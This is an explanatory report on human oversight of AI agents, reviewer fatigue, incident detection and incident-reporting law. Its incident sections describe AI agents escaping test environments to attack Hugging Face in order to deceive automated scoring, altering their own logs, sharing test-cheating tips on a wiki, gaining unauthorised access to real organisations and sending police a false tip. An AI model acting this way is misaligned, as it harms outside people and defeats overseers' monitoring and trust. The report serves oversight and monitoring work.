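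Inattentive reviewing could also distort decisions to loosen oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. That is sensible if reliability is judged by the outcomes of an agent's actions, but if it is judged by approval rates, inattentive reviewers will make an agent look reliable and the organisation will then review it even less.

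One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They partly accept another objection, that better tools and clearer records would solve the problem, but note that a tired person may not read the records.

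"Oversight degrades the overseer" is too strong as a general law. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. Some of the paper's other evidence is self-reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. The argument is most convincing for long sessions of repetitive approval, where Anthropic's experiment found the predicted decline.

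### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

A law that requires a human check may do harm if people often can't catch the system's errors, because the check makes a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and identifies two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore give agencies and the public a false sense of security, and allow governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior employee who approved the decision.

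IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how human review can fail. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), its providers assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes. Many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough, and some of its recommendations were unsafe.

Green proposes keeping people involved and requiring an agency to first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to use the algorithm. Adding a human wouldn't make an algorithm permissible if it violates basic rights or is untrustworthy.

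Requiring evidence in advance could delay useful systems, and the officials an algorithm assists also make mistakes. An agency also can't easily show that oversight works before anyone has tried it, though a staged pilot like Utah's could produce that evidence while physicians still approve every prescription. Green's central demand still holds despite these objections. Even Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

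### Remedies, and which of them people have tested

Mitchell and colleagues and the EDPS both list many ways to improve human checks. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Remedy | What the organisation does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | Has overseers record their own decision before they see the AI's | Experiments have reduced over-reliance, though users may dislike it |
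| Training on failures | Shows overseers real examples of the system's mistakes | Studies have found that it can reduce automation bias |
| Planted test cases | Slips known errors into the work | Established in X-ray security screening; newer for AI agents |
| Automated pre-check | Lets software block clear dangers first | Caught 89% of planted commands in Anthropic's own test |
| Practice without AI | Has staff do the task unaided at regular intervals | A proposal; the Polish study gives some reason for doubt |
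| Rotation and breaks | Limits how long anyone reviews the same system | Mainly a proposal for AI oversight |
| Authority to stop | Protects staff who override or halt the system | Supported by past failures, not by trials |

The simplest way to keep a person's judgement independent is to have them record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. In an ambulance control room, a clinician could listen to the call and choose a priority before the recommendation appears on the screen. This takes time, so it is better suited to the few decisions that could kill someone than to routine ones. The record also shows how often the clinician changes a correct decision to match a wrong recommendation.

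Software already tests security screeners by planting a fictional weapon in an X-ray image at unpredictable moments, then immediately telling them whether they caught it. An organisation that copies this method must make sure a planted case can't cause real harm. Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. A control room that plants a fake emergency call would need to remove it before anyone sends an ambulance.

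After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed 648 examinations without it, alongside 734 with it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall was real, practice without AI was not enough to prevent skill loss. Staff may also need feedback on their unaided work. A hospital could track each doctor's unaided results and arrange retraining when they drop, and a water company could time its staff as they run the pumps by hand.

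A reviewer who isn't allowed to say no provides no check. Written rules should give reviewers the authority to stop the system, including on nights and weekends, and protect anyone who halts it in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The organisation also has to accept some unnecessary stops. If managers treat each one as a failure, staff will learn not to make them, as the advisers in Poland did.

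### How many reviewers a system needs

Even alert reviewers with full authority can handle only so many cases. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions an hour, flags 1% of them for a person and each review takes three minutes:

reviewers needed = flagged cases per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If a system flags 100 cases an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the work requires five reviewers (100 × 3 ÷ 60). If activity then rises tenfold, the system flags 1,000 cases an hour, but the five reviewers can still handle only 100, leaving 900 unreviewed every hour. Keeping up would require either 50 reviewers or cutting each review to 18 seconds. The second option is dangerous because the records would still show that a person had reviewed everything.

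Five reviewers are also too few for an ordinary day, since they would have no time for breaks or difficult cases. They could never clear a backlog either, because new cases would take up all their time. Seven reviewers could handle 140 cases an hour. After a three-hour surge they would have 2,580 cases waiting, and at 40 spare reviews an hour they would need more than two and a half days to catch up. Staffing even five posts around the clock takes 840 hours a week, or 28 people if each can do 30 hours of careful review.

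Most organisations can't keep dozens of spare reviewers waiting for a surge, so they must decide beforehand what happens to cases nobody can review. Letting them through removes the check when conditions are most unusual. Holding them is safer if waiting is harmless, but Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco while they waited for answers. A better rule might be to restrict the system automatically when the queue gets too long. With five reviewers, for example, 25 waiting cases mean a 15-minute delay. The system could then stop accepting new work of the kind that generates the most flags, while reviewers handle the most dangerous cases first.

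The calculation also assumes that the flags are accurate. If one in 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged actions is harmful, about ten harmful actions an hour will bypass the reviewers. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time checking a random sample of unflagged actions. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and ensuring that the sample covers different groups of people.

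### Would built-in rules work better?

People miss errors so often that it may be better to build the right rules into the system from the start. Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* makes this case for emergency services and policing. If dispatch software sends too many police to minority neighbourhoods, he argues, officers who override it case by case don't fix the cause, which lies in the data and in the designers' choices about what counts as risk. Those choices are policy decisions, so people should debate them before the system is switched on.

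Santoro extends the argument to cases that seem to need human intuition. Officers looking for a suspicious van may rely on how, where and when it is being driven. If these cues are regular enough to guide an officer, he says, designers can build them into the system, which will apply them more consistently than people under pressure.

Anthropic's results support part of this. The automated check's success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer, and a large group of tired human reviewers would probably be harder to improve as quickly. After Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

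But built-in rules only cover what their designers thought of. Waymo's built-in confirmation rule failed in the San Francisco power cut. The automated check also missed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. As in Bainbridge's irony, the user then has to take over in the middle of a problem, perhaps after hours without looking closely.

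Santoro accepts that managers must keep watching for unintended results, so the disagreement is mostly about where to spend money and attention. Rules should come first wherever designers can describe the harm in advance, such as a payment above a limit or a command that deletes a database. People are more useful where the facts are disputed or the situation is new. Asking someone to approve thousands of routine actions to catch one harmful one makes little sense if a simple rule could have blocked it.

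### Signs that a check is only nominal

An inspector can learn a good deal from records that most organisations already have or could easily collect. These signs justify a closer look:

- Reviewers approve almost everything. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites.
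- Reviews are shorter than the time it takes to read the case, or take no longer when the case is complicated.
- The number of cases rises sharply, but the same staff clear them all without a backlog.
- Reviewers rarely ask for more information, even when the stakes are high.
- Nobody can describe the last time someone overrode the system, or those who did so suffered for it.
- The reviewer's pay or targets depend on approving the output.
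- Reviewers miss planted errors, especially late in a shift.

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its output. Time records can also mislead. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between code submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers think the code waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting it. An inspector should ask how long the reviewer had the case open.

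Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to any measure used to judge them. A reviewer who knows that a 99% approval rate looks bad can reject a few harmless cases at random. Planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer doesn't know which cases they are. Even a few can reveal a lapse in attention. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so three straight misses are a good reason to give the reviewer a break and recheck their recent approvals.

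## Noticing that an AI system is acting outside its authority

Reviewers can refuse only the actions that reach them. If an AI agent does something its operators never thought of, it may not trigger an approval request, and someone then has to discover the problem from a log, an odd flow of data or a complaint. In several incidents in 2026, discovery took days or months.

### Who might notice

The developer usually has the most detailed evidence. It can record every action an agent takes, and often the reasoning that the model writes out. But a large developer collects millions of these transcripts, and nobody reads most of them. The deployer can watch its own network, accounts and bills, and may notice an agent that contacts an unfamiliar server or runs up unexpected charges. The people affected see the damage, such as a strange login or a vandalised page, but may not realise that an AI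 agent caused it, or know whose agent it was. Outside researchers can piece together what happened from public traces, usually after the event.

People monitoring an AI system need to know what it has permission to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute did not specifically tell them to avoid other uses of the internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. Monitoring software can compare each connection with a list of approved addresses, but it can't check a limit that nobody has written down.

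### The main incidents of 2026

These incidents all happened during tests or developers' internal work. In most of them, the models ran without some of the safeguards that developers add to public versions.

| Conduct | Setting | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: an Anthropic model enters a real organisation's systems | Security test, safeguards off | Anthropic, about seven months later | Unauthorised access |
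| From April: Anthropic models enter three more organisations' systems | Security tests, safeguards off | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | Unauthorised access, including to several hundred rows of one company's data |
| Over about two months: OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | Tests | Moderators were deleting pages by June; the public learned in September | More than 15,000 edits by AI agents |
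| 8–13 July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Security test, reduced safeguards | Hugging Face first; OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the attack began | Intrusion into the company's systems |
| 18 July: an Anthropic model sends police a false tip | Exercise on randomly chosen web pages | Anthropic, which told the police after 81 days | The website marked the tip as spam |
| 25–28 July: agents target real people and organisations | AISI security test, safeguards off | AISI, about three days after the conduct began | None identified |

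### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, when agents running on them left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) come from OpenAI's own investigation. The dates of the intrusion come from a Hugging Face co-founder who spoke to Reuters.

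| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has hacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the hack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
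| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The timing condition is measured from when the system begins to go wrong. If that was 8 July, and serious harm began with the intrusion on 11 July, OpenAI had three days to notice, decide and stop the agents. Its alert came after 11 days, so even if it had then decided immediately and stopped the agents instantly, it would have been eight days late. If the harm became serious only at the end of the intrusion, OpenAI had five days, and the alert still came too late.

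OpenAI took about a day after the alert to find evidence against its own agents. If it had taken as long in early July, it would have had to receive the alert before 10 July to have any time to stop them.

By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents were OpenAI's, Hugging Face had contained the threat without OpenAI's help and called the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish what led OpenAI's staff to go through their logs that weekend, so Hugging Face's public announcement may have contributed. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

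The activity that led to the attack began in May. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack. Sources told Reuters that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's constraints, though Reuters could not link the notes to the July attack. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

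An alarm that only counted messages between agents might have gone off before the attack, without anyone having to read them. This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI trains its agents to communicate and some of that traffic was normal. But OpenAI also found that unintended communication had risen sharply during training, and software can detect a sharp rise.

A developer with limited staff could concentrate its monitoring on tasks that agents keep failing. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22% of the test, some of which may have been impossible. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions.

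The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, so an organisation that relies on logs needs to keep a copy where the agent can't change it. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

OpenAI says it now pays more attention to its models' written reasoning and their use of tools. The written reasoning may become less useful. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. A record of which servers an agent contacted is useful even if the agent never wrote down why it contacted them.

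### The German wiki

Before the Hugging Face attack, other OpenAI agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed this from the wiki. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

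The moderators could see that something was wrong, but only someone at OpenAI could stop the agents. The researchers found that the activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had discovered it and shut the agents down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the problem. It confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said at the time that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

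If the researchers' inference is right, OpenAI knew before the public did, and perhaps before July, that agents were coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Nobody outside the company can say whether acting on that knowledge would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A small website that finds strange automated activity also needs a way to reach the developer. Agents could identify their operator and give a contact address whenever they use an outside site, although an agent trying to hide might not.

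### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

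The conduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. Halving that response time would have saved at most 30 minutes, whereas the conduct had gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI accepts that dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise could have flagged or blocked the conduct sooner.

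In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, though one with a long queue of code to review might have approved it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

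### Anthropic's search through its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

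The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. In one of them, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry automatically removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic noticed it but too late for those 15 systems.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At three minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 230 years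 to review them.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search missed. Anthropic also used Claude to check Claude, so the model might miss in a transcript the same problem it missed while acting. The company could test for this by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts. People could also read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

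In October Anthropic disclosed further cases, which it considers much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described most of this conduct as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete its task.

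The false tip to Philadelphia police was one of these cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The 81 days include both the time taken to find the tip and the time taken to report it.

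The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the delay did no known harm. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic sent its warning.

The developers have since tried to notice unauthorised actions sooner. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor the company has built for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly obtain internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing real-time monitoring.

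The intervention time falls almost to zero for conduct that such a monitor recognises. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for this kind of approach after the AISI incident. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports him as saying that detection after the fact would not be enough. Searching old records is still worthwhile because it can reveal conduct that the monitor's designers did not think of.

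### What the tests show about systems in use

In its July cases, AISI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking, given the agents internet access and set them a hard security problem. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the problem without going beyond its intended scope. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the conduct in its own July cases. The July incidents therefore don't show that ordinary users' AI agents are secretly attacking other organisations.

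The frequencies found in tests also don't predict how often an AI system, such as a hospital's scheduling agent, will exceed its permissions in ordinary use. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 AISI runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first figure comes from a single difficult exercise and the second from a large mixture of tests, some of which the search may have misclassified.

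It is harder to know whether the models understood what they were doing. AISI could not be certain when its agents realised they were acting in the real world. Anthropic's models had false information about their surroundings, and one stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But an older model continued after recognising it had probably reached a real system. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

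Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins but less convincing for the milder cases from October, since some of them came from the company's internal use of Claude and involved common jobs such as filling in forms. Many ordinary tasks give an agent a goal and then a restriction that makes the goal harder to reach.

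Some evidence also comes from systems in use, including the deleted database and the unapproved purchase. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, where a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted a live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI. Staff notice an outage quickly, but they may see no symptom when an agent reads files it shouldn't.

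The tests are better evidence of how unauthorised actions are detected than of how often they occur. OpenAI and Anthropic built these models, had detailed records of what they did and employed specialists to study them, but still took between 11 days and seven months to notice. An ordinary deployer will often have fewer records and less expertise, though it will probably also run far fewer agents, which makes them easier to watch.

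### The proposed warning indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale from Level 0 to Level 5 and seven indicators that people could monitor. They borrow the method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack in advance and then look for evidence of each. The last column below lists possible ways for a deployer to check for each indicator.

| Indicator | Meaning | What a deployer could look for |
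|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate | Different behaviour when the system has reason to think nobody is checking |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Pressure on staff to approve something; unexplained messages between agents |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts | Reports that don't match the logs |
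| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Stop commands that fail; altered records |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or help beyond what the system has permission to use | New accounts, permissions, connections or charges |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but does harm in a new situation | Targets met while complaints rise |
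| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over successive deployments | Worse results on a fixed set of test cases |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful of these for an ordinary organisation, because it leaves records that software can compare with a list of permissions. It would have applied to the intrusions at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude entered. Scheming is much harder to establish, because it requires a judgement about what the system was trying to do. If an agent connects to a server it has no permission to use, the deployer has good enough reason to pause it without first making that judgement.

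The indicators overlap, so they are hard to count. An agent that falsifies a log creates a false belief, evades oversight and conceals an error, so one act could count as deception, scheming and self-preservation. Level 4 of the scale includes cases where three or more indicators converge. A single false log entry might therefore meet that part of the description, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues can't have intended.

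The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't fit the scale well. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it involved concealment and harmed a real company, which are features of Level 4. The scale, published five months before the attack, is based on the assumption that a test has no effects outside the test environment. Rating the setting and the consequences separately would solve this.

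Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, other research or products in use. If so, an indicator's appearance alone can no longer serve as a warning. An organisation would need to track whether the indicator is becoming more frequent or more serious, for instance by counting unauthorised connections per 1,000 tasks each month. The indicators don't come with thresholds for such measures, so a deployer would have to set its own.

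### Monitoring from public sources

Most of the evidence in these incidents belonged to the companies whose systems had misbehaved. Bollinger and colleagues ask how much outsiders could detect without it by using open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They draw on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and investigations. They consider both agents that escape and gather resources by themselves and agents that an institution has properly deployed but that gradually exceed their intended role. They give priority to the second case for now because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires.

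They list 12 kinds of observable trace and recommend starting with these:

- Conversations that users have published, in which an AI system deceives someone or ignores instructions. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has already collected hundreds of incidents this way.
- Unexpected connections between computers, or signs that a system has copied itself elsewhere. This includes traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models.
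- Gaps between what a system tells its operators and what it actually does.

The interviewees also considered it suspicious when a system does far more than its task requires, or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial aim. They found round-the-clock activity a less reliable sign, because ordinary automated software can do this too.

The main argument for public monitoring is that it is independent of the companies, which may be slow to look for their own failures or reluctant to publish them. The wiki episode supports that concern. The Nightingale researchers could study the wiki's edits without OpenAI's permission. But such evidence can arrive late. Their findings became public in September, about three months after the moderators had started deleting pages.

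Bollinger and colleagues accept that open-source methods alone can't reveal a loss of control as it happens, or establish one with much certainty. The most informative traces, such as a model's internal records, are often private. If an organisation runs an AI system entirely on its own computers, outsiders can see even less. When Bollinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, they had no confirmed cases of loss of control on which to test their methods.

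They are more optimistic about monitoring traffic to the cloud companies, which they call the most reliable means of detection available and say people can do without special access. But they also observe that the cloud companies are the ones able to see this traffic, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Monitoring it would also have helped little in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which had failed to notice them.

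Published conversations are easier to obtain, but searching them produces many false alarms. Suppose researchers scan a million conversations, 100 of which contain real misconduct, with software that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The software would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. People also publish jokes, role-play and edited screenshots, which researchers can't always tell apart from real failures without the developer's logs.

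Public monitoring is therefore better at finding patterns over months than at stopping an agent while it acts. If users suddenly reported more often that a particular model ignores instructions, a regulator could use those reports to decide which company's records to request, and a deployer could restrict the model while it investigates. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, funded from outside the AI industry, that would have data-sharing agreements with the companies that run the infrastructure. Without such agreements, the body would still depend on companies like OpenAI to find the next intrusion in their own logs.

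## Reporting an incident to the authorities

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when and how much to tell the public about their agents' intrusions. Reporting laws are meant to limit that choice by requiring companies to tell an authority about certain incidents within a fixed time. The thresholds for reporting are mostly high. In California, a developer whose model escapes its control usually doesn't have to report it unless someone is hurt.

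### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that dispatches ambulances, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

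- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Loss of control isn't on the list, so it counts only if it causes one of the listed results. A wrongful arrest, for example, could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights even if nobody is killed or injured. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

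A deployer's delay can leave the developer less time to report. Suppose a dispatch system wrongly closes an emergency call, the caller dies, and the control room learns of it on 1 March. The developer must report as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible, and the ten-day limit for deaths can run from the day the deployer became aware. If the control room waits a week before phoning the developer, only three days may remain. The developer can send an incomplete report and finish it later. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance makes the deployer responsible for reporting if the developer does not answer it within 24 hours.

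Essential services will often report under other rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 would apply only to breaches of fundamental rights. A water company would report a disrupted supply under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires an early warning within 24 hours.

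For general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for this, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which covers cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That deadline applies even if nobody is injured. But a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition, so a developer could argue that a breach with none of the four listed results isn't a serious incident.

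The Act also generally does not cover testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This makes incidents involving unreleased models harder to classify.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), the State of California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

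1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

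A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Loss of control that causes no death or injury is therefore reportable only if it causes damage on that scale or involves deception of the kind described. The law doesn't define "loss of control".

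Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a model is out of control and about to hurt someone but hasn't yet done so, the event may not meet the literal definition of a critical safety incident, in which case the 24-hour duty wouldn't apply. Lawmakers presumably didn't intend this gap, and a sensible developer would call the police even without a legal duty.

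The law covers internal use of AI models. The reporting form asks whether an incident was associated with internal use, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models. The law also covers most tests. Its exclusion applies only to deception that a test was designed to produce, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July.

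The law applies only to broad, adaptable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A specialised system that drives a taxi or analyses brain scans would probably not be covered, no matter how much harm it caused.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four definitions but cuts the normal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. A Californian developer could therefore spend weeks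 deciding whether a model's behaviour was really deceptive before the 15 days began.

### Britain and China

The British and Chinese rules are part of cybersecurity law and place the main duty on whoever runs the affected network. They don't depend on whether AI was involved or anyone was injured.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services such as energy, water, transport and health, along with data centres and many IT suppliers, to report incidents that have, or are likely to have, a significant impact. An AI developer would not have to report an incident merely because its model had caused it, and an internal test would be reportable only if it affected a regulated network.

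China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. They cover software faults as well as attacks, and sort incidents into four grades, all but the lowest of which must be reported. An incident must be reported if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Loss of control of an AI system is not a separate ground for reporting.

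### The deadlines compared

| Rules | Time limit for the first report | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | High-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty in force since August 2025 |
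| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | In force from January 2027 |
| UK bill | 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | Bill, as introduced |
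| China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 2 hours for central government bodies; 4 hours for most others | The network operator discovers the incident | In force since November 2025 |

### The July intrusion as an example

The intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The table shows when each time limit would have expired, assuming the event was reportable.

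| Time limit | From the alert on 19 July | From the evidence on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 July | 21 July |
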